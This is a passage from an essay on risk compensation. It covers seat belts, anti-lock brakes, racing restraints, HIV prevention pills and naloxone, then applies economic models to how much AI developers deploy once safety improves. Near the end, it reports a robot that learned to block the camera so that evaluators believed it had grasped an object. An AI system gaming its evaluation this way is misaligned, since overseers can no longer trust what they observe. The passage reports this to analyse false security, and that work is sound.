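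In a recent review, *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) see a larger problem. They observe that crash tests and police reports suggest belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole states find about 10 percent or less. They attribute much of the gap to researchers who look only at crashes and so miss any change in how often people crash. But the higher figures measure the effect of wearing a belt, while the lower ones mostly measure the effect of a law that persuades some people to wear one. About 30 percent of people wore belts where there was no law. From that starting point, if a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45 percent, a law that raises use by 22 points should reduce occupant deaths by about 11 percent, and one that raises it by 11 points should reduce them by about 6 percent. Cohen and Einav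 estimated reductions of roughly 6 and 4 percent. On this rough calculation, the laws achieved between 50 and 70 percent of what crash tests predict, so careless driving can have offset at most 30 to 50 percent of the gain, and probably less.

These studies count deaths, so they would miss a rise in minor crashes. Cohen and Einav mention a 1991 study by Asch and colleagues that did look at accidents. It found fewer deaths per accident but significantly more accidents after a seat belt law passed. But this finding comes from a single change in the law, and something else may have caused the extra accidents.

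### Anti-lock brakes

Long before Peltzman, psychologists suspected that drivers would offset the benefit of better brakes. Vrolix quotes a 1938 paper by Gibson and Crooks, who thought a driver would soon learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before. Researchers were able to test this with anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking so that the driver can steer while braking hard.

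Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with and without anti-lock brakes. This avoided a problem in most studies of car safety, where careful drivers can choose the safer cars. The researchers collected accident records from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The cabs with anti-lock brakes did not have significantly fewer accidents. The researchers identified six ways drivers offset the benefit of the brakes. For example, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some had a false sense of security because they overestimated the brakes in some conditions.

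American crash data looked similar. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, reported that cars with anti-lock brakes had more single-vehicle crashes, almost enough to cancel the brakes' safety advantage. But when NHTSA lent people six cars fitted with recording instruments, for one month with anti-lock brakes and one month without, the brakes made no significant difference to any of its measures of driving. Maheshri and Winston distrust such experiments because people may drive differently when they know they are being recorded. The extra crashes may also have a cause other than riskier driving. Anti-lock brakes let drivers steer during a panic stop, so some may swerve off the road, which would add single-vehicle crashes even if people drove no faster and followed no more closely.

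### Stock-car racing

NASCAR, which runs the main stock-car races in the United States, has much better records than are available for public roads. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) uses its races from 1972 to 1993 to compare the same drivers on the same tracks as cars became safer. Drivers became more reckless, but total injuries still fell, so the recklessness offset only part of the safety gain.

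Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, studied a later device, the head-and-neck restraint, a stiff collar attached to the helmet that stops the head from snapping forward. NASCAR made it compulsory in 2001, the year its star driver Dale Earnhardt died in a crash. Drivers had worried that it would trap them in a burning car, but they could get out about as quickly with it on, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers' Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Pope and Tollison found that the rule "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury" but increased the number of accidents per race. The risk to spectators and pit crews also rose.

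Of the devices here, this restraint is the most like a catastrophe safeguard, because it only matters once the car has hit something. Better brakes change how a car behaves before a crash, so they can cause or prevent accidents in several ways. If the restraint led to more accidents, it must be because people drove differently, just as a pathogen filter could lead to more wrong drug doses only through people's behaviour. The weakness of the evidence is that all drivers had to wear the restraint from about the same time, so other changes could have affected the results. For example, tracks began to install energy-absorbing walls in 2002, which would also have reduced injuries.

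Most drivers were probably better off, since they wrecked more cars but were less likely to die. Spectators and pit crews faced more danger without the collar's protection.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior*, a study of Formula One, found a larger effect. On average, drivers' behavior fully offset the safety changes made between 1963 and 1973, leaving the number of driver casualties unchanged. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them than to safety changes in general.

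Ordinary driving shows less of this, probably because fear isn't what limits most drivers. A racing driver may win by going slightly faster, and the main reason not to is the danger of a crash, so if the danger falls, the driver can use the extra safety to speed up. A commuter has to deal with traffic, speed limits and passengers, and gains only a minute or two by speeding. Fatal accidents are also so rare, at about one death for every 85 million miles of driving in the United States in 2017, that a commuter wouldn't notice if the danger halved. In the terms used earlier, fear is a binding restraint on racing drivers, as it is on a company that withholds a finished model out of fear, but mostly not on ordinary drivers.

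Israeli police records provide some support for this. Vertlib and colleagues, in *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* (2023), found that drivers of cars with certain safety systems got more speeding tickets, but only among those who also had parking tickets. People already inclined to break rules may have been the ones who wanted to drive faster. This is only a correlation, and people who like to speed might also choose better-equipped cars. Part of the contrast between racing and the road may also come from the data, since an offset is easier to detect when every lap is recorded.

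The people in charge of a sport sometimes also respond to its safety record. A post on Econlib reports that in 2006, after five years without a death, a racing team's president complained of an "undeserved complacency". By early 2010, NASCAR wanted rougher racing. ABC News' *The New NASCAR* (2010) reports that NASCAR's president, Mike Helton, announced rule changes with the words "If you ain't rubbing, you ain't racing."

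### Risk compensation as an argument against safety rules

By 1984, according to Graham and Garber's *Evaluating the Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, many researchers agreed with Peltzman that the federal standards had failed to save lives, and inferred that safer cars led to more dangerous driving. Opponents of regulation still use the idea. Mises Wire, a libertarian site, argues that no regulator can ever be sure a new safety device will help. Econlib's *Damar Hamlin and Sam Peltzman* suggests that American football might be safer without most of its protective equipment. News coverage of the racing research also overstated its findings. Insurance Journal ran the headline *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) above an article reporting that total injuries fell.

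A favourite illustration is the economist Armen Alchian's proposal to mount a spear on every steering wheel, pointing at the driver's heart. People would surely drive more carefully, but because the spear is a huge and constant threat, the example shows only that drivers respond to danger at all. We can't infer from it whether a padded dashboard makes them 1 percent or 100 percent more reckless.

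The repeal of motorcycle helmet laws tested what happens when protection is removed. In 1976 the US Congress stopped penalizing states that had no helmet law, and about half the states repealed or weakened theirs within a few years. Opponents of the laws appealed mainly to personal freedom, but some also argued that helmets made riders careless. Deaths then rose more in states that repealed their laws than in states that kept them, which suggests that riders without helmets did not become careful enough to make up for the lost protection.

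Research on bicycle helmets also gives the argument little support. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists with helmets take more risks. Eighteen found no support for the idea, three had mixed results, and the two that clearly supported it came from the same laboratory. In many of the studies, helmet wearers rode more safely. Cautious people may be more likely to wear helmets, which could hide a small effect, but a large one should have shown up more often.

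Some critics go too far in the other direction. *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, says that Peltzman's results have "since proven to be erroneous". That is fair for his claim that the rules saved no lives, but the racing studies support the broader idea that safer equipment can change how people drive. Maheshri and Winston, who also take behaviour seriously, cite research in which driver-assistance systems reduced accidents of all types by 11 to 14 percent, with the effect of any change in driving included. But they argue that governments overestimate the benefits of such devices and require them too early, at a cost to buyers who don't value them.

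For a safety rule to make people less safe, riskier behavior would have to offset more than 100 percent of its benefit. Peltzman and the Formula One study come closest to showing this, but they found that deaths or casualties stayed about level. The evidence that lesser harm rose is stronger, though it comes mainly from racing.

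## HIV prevention pills and overdose reversal drugs

A seat belt protects against broken ribs as well as death, so the car studies can't neatly separate the worst outcome from lesser ones. Two medicines make this easier because, like a pathogen filter on an AI model, each protects against one severe harm but not against related ones. Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a pill that people without HIV take to avoid catching it, and it does nothing against chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis. Naloxone reverses an overdose of heroin or another opioid but does not treat the addiction.

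### Condoms and other infections after PrEP

The review *PROFILAXIS PREEXPOSICION AL VIH* reports that daily PrEP lowers the risk of catching HIV by more than 90 percent if people take the pills. A man who takes them daily would need about ten times as many risky encounters to return to his original level of risk. Someone who stops using condoms and often forgets the pills could reach that level with far fewer encounters.

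The placebo trials of PrEP couldn't show whether it makes people careless, because participants didn't know if they had the real pill and so had little reason to feel protected. Traeger, Schroeder and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Pre-exposure Prophylaxis for the Prevention of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Infection*, therefore reviewed 17 studies of men who have sex with men and transgender women in which the participants knew what they were taking. Eight had usable figures on other sexually transmitted infections. The odds of a rectal chlamydia diagnosis were 59 percent higher on PrEP. The odds of any sexually transmitted infection were 24 percent higher, though the margin of error for that figure just included no change.

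None of the studies found a significant rise in the share of men who had any sex without a condom. But in one American group, men had sex without a condom with more partners on average, while their total number of partners stayed the same. In another, more men never used condoms. Apparently, men who already sometimes skipped condoms began to skip them more often.

Only one of the 17 studies, a British trial called PROUD, randomly assigned its participants, 544 in all, to get PrEP at once or after a wait. Traeger and colleagues list it among the studies with signs of riskier behaviour, because more men reported receptive sex without a condom with ten or more partners. Yet *Efficacy and Safety of Oral TDF-Based Pre-exposure Prophylaxis*, another review, reports that in the trial's pilot phase other infections were about as common with PrEP as without it.

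### How testing inflates the rise

Men on PrEP see a doctor every few months for a new prescription, and usually have tests for other infections at the same visit. Many of these infections cause no symptoms. Suppose 100 men each catch one such infection a year, and it clears by itself after three months. Testing each man once a year, on a random date, would find about 25 of the infections. Testing each man every three months would find all 100, so diagnoses would quadruple even if nobody changed his behaviour.

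In a large PrEP programme in the Australian state of Victoria, diagnoses of sexually transmitted infections among participants new to PrEP rose 71 percent, from 55 per 100 people in the year before they joined to 94 per 100 people a year afterwards. But tests per person also rose, from 8.5 to 12.9 a year (counting the test for each infection separately), and adjusting for the extra tests reduced the rise in diagnoses to 21 percent. *Questioning risk compensation* followed 1,326 PrEP users in the Copenhagen area between 2019 and 2022. Their diagnoses more than doubled, but tests per person rose even faster, and the increase after adjusting for testing was 35 percent.

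The adjusted figures could be wrong in either direction. Men with symptoms or many partners get tested more often, so adjusting for testing can hide part of a real increase. Some men also start PrEP just when they expect to take more risks, and comparing the same men before and after would count that as an effect of the pill. A result from Victoria suggests that at least some of the effect is real. Participants who had used PrEP before joining the study had no significant rise after adjustment, which is expected if people change their behaviour when they first become protected. But the estimates for previous and new users overlap, so this evidence is weak.

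The extra infections also seem to be concentrated in a fairly small group. In New South Wales, the share of users with at least one infection did not clearly change, at 50 percent in the year before PrEP and 52 percent in the year after, according to *Comparison of Trends in Rates of Sexually Transmitted Infections*. The share with two or more positive results rose from 16 to 20 percent. In Victoria, a quarter of the participants accounted for three quarters of infections. Among women, *Impact of daily, oral pre-exposure prophylaxis* found no clear sign of riskier behaviour.

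Records of AI failures have the same weakness. If a company releases a model more widely and also makes problems easier to report, it will receive more reports per user even if the model fails no more often. Comparing incident counts before and after a new safeguard is therefore of little use unless one also knows how thoroughly people were looking for failures in each period.

### Naloxone laws in the United States

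Naloxone blocks the effect of opioids on the nervous system, usually within two or three minutes. American doctors could traditionally prescribe it only to the person at risk, who cannot use it once unconscious. By mid-2017 every state allowed friends, relatives or other bystanders to get it from a pharmacy.

The states changed their rules at different times, and *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (Doleac and Mukherjee, 2018) uses this variation to estimate the rules' effect. If emergency visits rise by 20 percent in a state with a new law and by 5 percent in states without one, the method, called difference-in-differences, attributes the 15-point difference to the law. It works only if the states would have followed the same trend without the new law, so Doleac and Mukherjee also adjusted for each state's earlier trend and for other opioid laws.

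They found that in urban areas up to the end of 2015, the laws raised opioid-related emergency visits by 15 percent. Opioid-related thefts rose by 30 percent, but from a very low base of about two per million residents a month across all the places in their data. Deaths did not change on average but rose by 14 percent in the Midwest. Riskier drug use may have offset all of naloxone's benefit on average and outweighed it in the Midwest. Alternatively, the early laws may have put too little naloxone into people's hands to save many lives.

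Doleac and Mukherjee wrote that naloxone could increase drug use in two ways. People might take more risks because an overdose is less likely to kill them, or people it saves might keep using drugs. Their data could not separate the two. For example, a woman who survives an overdose in January thanks to naloxone and has another in June adds an emergency visit without having become more reckless. According to the health care writer Jan Greene, critics also objected that a naloxone rescue is supposed to end in a hospital visit, so visits ought to rise. The objection is fair, but if better rescues explained the whole increase, deaths should have fallen.

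A bigger problem is that most states passed the laws in 2014 or later, when fentanyl, an opioid much stronger than heroin, was spreading through the illegal drug supply. Doleac and Mukherjee suspected that access to naloxone had encouraged fentanyl use. But if fentanyl reached some states for other reasons soon after their laws passed, the comparison would wrongly count the resulting overdoses as an effect of naloxone. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* also found more deaths after naloxone laws, including more from cocaine. Naloxone doesn't reverse cocaine overdoses, so access to it seems unlikely to lead people to take more cocaine. The spread of fentanyl into other drugs seems a more likely explanation.

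The study may also contain simpler errors. In *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, Alexeev (2026) reanalysed the journal version and reported incorrect dates for the laws, search data whose source can't be verified, and invalid statistical tests. After correcting these problems, he found no rise in emergency admissions. *Replication Study Refutes Naloxone “Moral Hazard” Paper*, an article in Filter, a magazine sympathetic to naloxone, adds that Alexeev found quarters missing from the hospital data for 15 states.

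### Why the studies disagree

The main contrary result on deaths comes from *With a Little Help from My Friends*, which covers 1999 to 2014 and finds 9 to 11 percent fewer opioid deaths where states had adopted naloxone laws. It uses yearly, statewide figures, and Doleac and Mukherjee think their monthly, local figures and longer list of other laws give a more precise answer. Studies also define naloxone laws differently. *When effects cannot be estimated* (2021) counts a state as having one if any of four provisions was in force for most of the year, while Doleac and Mukherjee count only rules that opened up access at pharmacies.

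*Using Policy and Innovation to Improve Life-Saving Access to Naloxone* (Peet, Powell and Pacula, 2024) offers a better explanation. Giving naloxone usually meant filling a syringe and injecting it, which took some training, until a nasal spray called Narcan came on the market in early 2016. Before the spray, laws that let pharmacies dispense naloxone directly added only about 1.4 pharmacy claims per 100,000 residents each quarter. After it arrived, the increase in the same states was about 9.2. Deaths from heroin and prescription opioids did not fall significantly before the spray. They fell slightly afterwards in states with older laws, and more clearly in states that passed their laws once the spray was on sale. Deaths involving fentanyl did not fall in either group, perhaps because one dose of naloxone is often too little to reverse a fentanyl overdose.

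If that is right, one or two extra prescriptions per 100,000 people can hardly have raised emergency visits by 15 percent, or cut deaths by 10 percent. Pharmacies aren't the only source of naloxone, since community groups hand it out too. In Baltimore, a city programme went from handing out 42 kits a month to 769 after Maryland's law took effect in October 2015, but that was almost at the end of the period Doleac and Mukherjee studied. Many of the early estimates, favourable and unfavourable, may reflect other things happening in those states.

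Researchers have also followed individual drug users. Tse, Djordjevic and colleagues (2022), in *Does naloxone provision lead to increased substance use?*, reviewed seven studies with 2,578 participants. Five of these measured heroin use, and none found an overall increase after people received naloxone. Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, found no change in how often 1,328 people injected drugs after the training.

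These studies measure risk-taking more directly than hospital or police records, in which someone who survives an overdose can be mistaken for a new risk-taker. But people who sign up for naloxone training may be unusually careful, and the studies can't detect people who start using opioids because naloxone makes them seem safer. *Naloxone expansion is not associated with increases in adolescent heroin use* (2023) partly fills the second gap with data from 44 states.

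Fear of death may not be what limits most people's opioid use, in which case having naloxone available would do little to increase it. Naloxone can also cause sudden, unpleasant withdrawal, whereas a racing driver suffers nothing similar when a head restraint works. The ten patients interviewed for *Nobody Wants to Be Narcan’d* did not take more opioids when naloxone was at hand, and tended to be more careful because they dreaded withdrawal.

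### Adding a measure against the lesser harm

PrEP shows that a safeguard can be worth using even if it increases lesser harms. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 men would catch HIV in a year without PrEP. At 90 percent protection, the pills prevent 18 of those infections. If the men otherwise resemble the first-time users in Victoria, and PrEP caused the entire adjusted 21 percent rise, they also have about 116 extra cases of chlamydia, gonorrhoea or syphilis. Antibiotics usually cure these, while HIV requires lifelong treatment, so most people would accept the exchange. The extra infections still do harm, particularly as gonorrhoea becomes resistant to antibiotics.

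The balance also looks favourable for naloxone, although the evidence on deaths is less clear. *Take-home naloxone (THN) economic evaluation*, from the European Union's drugs agency (EUDA), cites a review of ten economic studies, all of which judged community distribution worth its cost. Even the critics didn't want to withdraw naloxone. The journal version of Doleac and Mukherjee's *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime* (2022) gives it "a clear and important role in harm reduction" but expects a limited effect on deaths "without complementary efforts".

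Treatment for addiction is the obvious complement to naloxone. In their 2018 analysis, deaths rose more after a naloxone law in places with fewer treatment centres, though such places may differ in other ways too. Peet and colleagues found that, once the nasal spray was available, more people entered treatment in states whose laws made naloxone easy to get. Naloxone had presumably saved some of those people's lives. The specialists consulted for *Expert views on state-level naloxone access laws* thought that naloxone laws with no link to prevention or treatment would not directly reduce addiction or nonfatal overdoses.

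With PrEP, the second measure is regular testing for sexually transmitted infections and treatment of any that are found. US health officials recommend a test every three to six months (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Sexually Transmitted Infection (STI) Testing Patterns Among Individuals Using Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis*). Testing inflates the number of diagnoses but can lower the number of infections, because a man who gets antibiotics after six weeks has less time to infect others than a man who never learns he is infected.

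There is some evidence that frequent testing reduces sexually transmitted infections. *A Prospective Incidence Study on Sexually Transmitted Infections and HIV* describes 1,017 men at high risk, most of them on PrEP, who were tested every three months for up to a year. New cases of chlamydia fell by 24 percent and gonorrhoea by 26 percent, while syphilis stayed level. The study had no similar group that was tested less often, so it can't show that testing caused the declines. Men who joined during a risky period might have started taking fewer risks anyway.

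PrEP has an advantage over naloxone because the prescription brings people back to the clinic, whereas a person revived from an overdose can walk away. A misuse filter is more like naloxone. It can block a request about pathogens, but it gives the company no information about wrong drug doses, so someone would have to require a separate check for those as a condition of the wider release.

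## A model of one developer deciding how much to deploy

The studies of cars and medicines measured how much of a safety gain people gave up, but they can't show what would have made people give up more. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell (2024) used a model simple enough to solve by hand to find out which conditions would make a single AI developer give up more or less of a safety gain. One example he had in mind was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. This makes models more reliable, so companies may feel comfortable releasing more capable and perhaps more dangerous ones. Trammell took no position on how large this effect is for AI.

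### How more safety work can lower the chance of survival

In the model, a system either causes an existential catastrophe as soon as the developer deploys it or proves safe. C is how capable the system is, or how widely the developer deploys it, and S is how much safety work people have done on it. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where e is about 2.718. The chance is 1 when C is zero, falls as C rises, and rises with S. If C and S are both 1, it is 0.37, and doubling S raises it to 0.61.

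If everyone survives, the developer gets C + k, where k is the value it places on life without the system. A catastrophe counts as zero, and one unit of C is whatever increase is worth one unit to the developer. The developer therefore chooses C to make this product as large as possible:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

A small increase in C raises the second factor at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the first at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer benefits from raising C until the two rates are equal, at C + k = S. The best choice is therefore C = S − k, or no deployment if S is smaller than k.

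Suppose k is 1 and S is 2. The developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or about 0.61. If outside researchers doubled S to 4 and the developer kept C at 1, the chance of survival would rise to 0.78. But the developer's best choice is now C = 3, which lowers the chance of survival to e^(−3/4), or about 0.47. The extra safety work alone would have cut the chance of catastrophe by 17 percentage points, but the developer's response adds 31, an offset of nearly 180 percent.

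This happens because k is fixed. Doubling S halves the rate at which extra capability reduces the chance of survival, so the developer raises C until C + k has also doubled, from 2 to 4. Since k stays at 1, C triples from 1 to 3. If k were zero, C would exactly double, and the chance of survival would stay at 0.37 however much safety work people did. Only a developer with a negative k, who thinks life without AI is worse than being wiped out, would offset less than the full safety gain. Trammell presumes that most developers have a positive k.

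He compares this kind of safety work to an improvement in carrot farming. The improvement makes carrots cheaper, so a government that wanted people to eat more potatoes would be unwise to pay for it. Similarly, the developer in the model chooses between capability and survival, and safety work lets it give up less survival for each unit of capability.

The developer does better by its own values, going from 0.61 × 2, or 1.2, to 0.47 × 4, or 1.9. It accepts more danger because it gets a much more useful system. People who gain less from the system, or who are happier without it, might not want that trade.

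The model deliberately leaves out the developer's own safety work. The developer may do less of this work if outsiders do more, which economists call crowding out. Trammell distinguishes this from risk compensation, in which the developer raises C. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) gives an example of crowding out in which one firm builds a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a specialized use. A weak safety rule that applies only to the second firm can make the final product less safe than having no rule, because the first firm can rely on the second to reach the legal minimum and so invests very little in safety.

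### When the developer has little more to gain

So far, the developer could always gain more by raising C. Suppose instead that it gains nothing by raising C above 1. With S at 4, it still chooses C = 1, the chance of survival is 0.78, and the backfire no longer occurs.

| Safety work (S) | C without a cap | Chance of survival | C with a cap of 1 | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
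| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.90 |

With the cap, survival first falls and then recovers. Trammell thinks flying followed the same pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, because flying recklessly would get passengers little more than a slightly cheaper ticket.

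We should therefore expect safety work to backfire only if two conditions hold. The developer must prefer going without the system to a catastrophe (k is positive), and fear of catastrophe must be keeping C far below its cap. The second condition also fits the contrast between racing drivers and commuters.

Trammell's more speculative example is heroin. People use it much less than alcohol, presumably because it is so dangerous, and it kills fewer people. If heroin became exactly as safe as alcohol, he thinks more people might eventually use it than now drink, and it might kill more people than alcohol does today. The naloxone studies found little sign of such an effect, but naloxone doesn't prevent addiction or withdrawal, so it removes only some of the dangers that keep people away from heroin.

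A hard cap makes the change too abrupt, since the developer responds fully to safety work up to S = 2 and then not at all. If the benefits of C level off gradually, the developer always has some room to expand, so greater deployment offsets a little of each safety gain even when the technology is already very safe. Trammell expects the offset to be partial in most real cases. The two conditions often fail, and people also take time to respond to a safer system, so the risk is lower until they do. This delay also makes the offset hard to notice. If a researcher sees no faster deployment in the month after publishing a safety paper, that is very little evidence that the offset won't happen later.

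The size of the backfire also depends on the formula for survival. If the chance of survival is 1 − C²/S, small values of C are almost harmless, but the danger rises steeply as C grows. With k at zero, the offset is again full and survival stays at two thirds. With k at 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 lowers survival only from 0.85 to 0.81, compared with a fall from 0.61 to 0.47 under the first formula. Nobody knows which formula better describes AI, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how large the effect would be for a real company.

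### Whether developers hold back at all

A commenter on Trammell's post argued that the second condition probably fails for AI, because nobody in 2024 was holding back much out of concern for safety and perhaps nobody ever would. If developers go at nearly full speed until they either succeed or cause a disaster, safety work reduces risk, as one would ordinarily expect.

Trammell agreed about the AI systems of the time, which he considered neither very capable nor very dangerous. But he expected this to change once developers could build systems with enormous potential benefits and large risks, because developers would then have far more to gain by going further than they dared.

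The same reader made another objection that applies even if developers do hold back. A disaster is most likely to come from whichever developer underestimates the risk most. Much safety research helps developers agree on how dangerous their systems are, which may stop the most optimistic one from pressing ahead. In the model, such research corrects the developer's estimate of the danger without adding to S, so it doesn't make extra capability less risky to deploy. Trammell welcomed the point and said the aim should be to keep safety research that way.

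### When the developer misjudges its safeguards

The developer in the model knows exactly how safe its system is. Suppose instead that it always believes people have done twice as much safety work as they have. With k at 1, it then chooses C = 2S − 1, and the chance of survival is 0.22 when S is 2 and 0.17 when S is 4. Both figures are much lower than for a developer that judges correctly, but doubling the safety work from 2 to 4 cuts the chance of survival by 22 percent for either developer. Overestimating safety work by a constant factor therefore lowers the chance of survival without changing the proportional effect of new safety work.

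Misjudging how much the new work achieved matters much more. Suppose the developer correctly judges S to be 2, and then researchers raise S to 4. If the developer notices no improvement, it keeps C at 1, and the chance of survival is 0.78. If it judges the improvement correctly, the chance is 0.47. If it thinks S has reached 8, it chooses C = 7, and the chance is 0.17. In the last case, a false sense of security adds to the risk compensation that would have happened anyway.

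*Safeguarding the Safeguards*, by Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, treats false security as a separate problem and describes several ways it could arise from alignment work, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. People may misjudge a system. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, and the human evaluators thought it had succeeded. A method may also work on current systems but fail on stronger ones, while its success persuades people that AI in general is under control. Guest and colleagues suggest that Microsoft's release of its Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, without fixing its obvious misbehaviour may even have been good for the world, because it alerted many people to the problem and did little harm. Finally, companies may do safety work mainly to look responsible.

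Most of their remedies aim to provide better information. Outside auditors should assess high-risk systems, because auditors have less reason than the developer to conclude that a system is ready. Researchers should state whether they expect a method to keep working on more capable models. Developers should also keep the ability to change or withdraw a system after release, for instance by offering it as an online service instead of publishing its weights. This last remedy helps even if everyone misjudged the system at release.

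Trammell notes that a developer that underestimates its safeguards will offset less of the gain, so in principle someone could raise S without the developer knowing. This would rarely work in practice, because the developer has to know about a safety method to use it.

### An example with two kinds of harm

The only harm in Trammell's model is a catastrophe, so the model can't show what happens to moderate harm. The following example and its numbers are invented for illustration.

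A developer chooses an amount of deployment, D, which brings a benefit of 10D − D²/2. The first units are worth almost 10 each, and later ones are worth less. Each unit carries an expected catastrophe loss of 6, all of which the developer bears. Each unit also causes moderate harm, but the developer bears only 1 of it, and users and bystanders bear the rest. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) supports this last assumption in general terms, noting that society may bear many AI harms as it bears the harms of pollution.

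The developer expands until the benefit of one more unit, 10 − D, equals its own cost of 7 per unit, so it chooses D = 3. Then a safeguard cuts the catastrophe cost from 6 to 1 per unit. The developer's cost per unit falls to 2, and it chooses D = 8.

With the filter, catastrophe is less likely and its expected cost falls from 18 to 8, even though deployment more than doubles. Moderate harm rises by a factor of 8/3, because the developer deploys more units and the filter doesn't reduce the harm each one does in ordinary use.

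Whether the safeguard makes society worse off depends on h, the total moderate harm per unit deployed, including the developer's share. Without the safeguard, the benefit is 25.5 and the expected loss from catastrophe is 18, so net welfare is 7.5 − 3h. With it, the benefit is 48 and the expected loss is 8, so net welfare is 40 − 8h. Society is worse off with the safeguard only if h is greater than 6.5, which means other people bear more than five times as much of the moderate harm as the developer does.

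With h at 6.5, net welfare before the safeguard is −12, so society would have been better off with no deployment at all. The safeguard then allows more deployment, which was already doing more harm than good. If h is between 2.5 and 5, the safeguard instead turns a net loss into a net gain.

A weaker safeguard looks worse:

| Catastrophe cost per unit | Deployment | Expected catastrophe cost | Society is worse off if h exceeds |
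|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (no safeguard) | 3 | 18 | |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

A safeguard that cuts the danger per unit of deployment by a third raises even the expected loss from catastrophe, because the developer responds by deploying two thirds more. That loss falls below 18 only if the safeguard cuts the danger per unit by more than half.

The example also unrealistically assumes that the developer bears the whole cost of a catastrophe. If a catastrophe costs society ten times as much as it costs the developer, the developer's choices stay the same, but the strong safeguard, which cuts the cost per unit from 6 to 1, now saves society 100 units of expected catastrophe cost. The extra moderate harm would outweigh that safeguard's benefits only if h exceeded 24.5. The weak safeguard, which cuts the cost per unit only to 4, adds 20 units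 of expected catastrophe cost and makes society worse off even if there is no moderate harm. People who fear catastrophe most therefore have good reason to want strong safeguards and to distrust weak ones.

The example illustrates a more general result. *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) models people who each choose how careful to be, when each person's carelessness endangers the others. The value of a small safety improvement is the direct gain if nobody changes their behaviour, plus the effect of each person's changed behaviour on the others. People's own changes barely affect themselves, because they are small departures from what was already the best choice for them. If the improvement leads people to do more of something that harms others, it is worth less than the direct gain, and its value can be negative.

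In their model, devices that make an accident less severe, such as seat belts, always make people less careful, but devices that make an accident less likely can make people either more or less careful. Better brakes, for example, may give a driver more reason to pay attention, and the extra attention would add to the safety gain from the brakes.

### The dangerous valley

Guest and colleagues describe the same conflict of interest in terms of how safe a system is. If it is very unsafe, even a selfish developer won't deploy it, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If it is very safe, the developer deploys it and little goes wrong. They call the range in between a dangerous valley, where deployment is good for the developer but bad for society. Safety work does harm if it moves a system into this valley but not past it.

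The valley can be wide in the capped version of Trammell's model. Suppose everyone else gains as much from the system as the developer does but values life without it at 5, while the developer values it at 1. The developer starts to deploy as soon as S passes 1. Everyone else can then expect only 0.61 × 6, or about 3.6, at S = 2 and about 4.7 at S = 4, both less than the 5 they have without the system. They are better off with the system only once S passes about 5.5, so the valley runs from 1 to about 5.5.

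No one in this example misjudges the risk, so better information wouldn't help. Guest and colleagues add that a developer unsure of the risk could also enter the valley without realizing it. They think regulators and anyone else who influences a release can face the same problem. It can also arise before release, when a developer decides whether to start or continue training a model that might be dangerous even in the laboratory.

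*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) came close to the same idea a year earlier. Carlsmith argued that developers have strong reasons not to release an AI system that will seek power in unintended ways, and that people can adjust how they use a technology as its safety changes. He therefore worried less about systems too unreliable to be useful than about systems that behave well enough to be attractive.

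*AI Safety* reaches a similar conclusion with its rock-climber argument, in which safety measures only postpone a certain failure. One reply is that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. This is true in the capped version of Trammell's model, where C stops at 1 and every addition to S then raises survival, but not in the uncapped version, where C grows proportionally faster than S. *AI Safety* is pessimistic about this because safety measures depend on fallible people and the last steps towards perfect reliability are the hardest. Another response is to limit the damage from a failure, as a net would for the climber. But by Hoy and Polborn's reasoning, people who know there is a net will take less care.

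Guest and colleagues propose remedies for the valley that would change who decides or what the decider gains. A regulator could license deployments, and governments and companies could limit how many developers can release a dangerous system by restricting access to very large computing clusters or protecting model weights from theft. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that restricting access to computing could concentrate power in a few hands. They also mention a "Windfall Clause", under which developers would share profits above some very high level. In the two-harm example, a rule that took half of the developer's benefit would reduce deployment after the safeguard from 8 to 6.

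A license could do more, because the regulator could set deployment directly. If the regulator kept D at 3 after the safeguard arrived, society would be 15 units better off than before, whatever the value of h, the moderate harm per unit of deployment. Letting deployment grow to 8 would be better than holding it at 3 only if h were below 3.5, so the regulator would need to know roughly how large h is. Guest and colleagues are confident that measures like these can contain the problem well enough to keep alignment work highly beneficial overall.

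### Which safety work developers are least likely to offset

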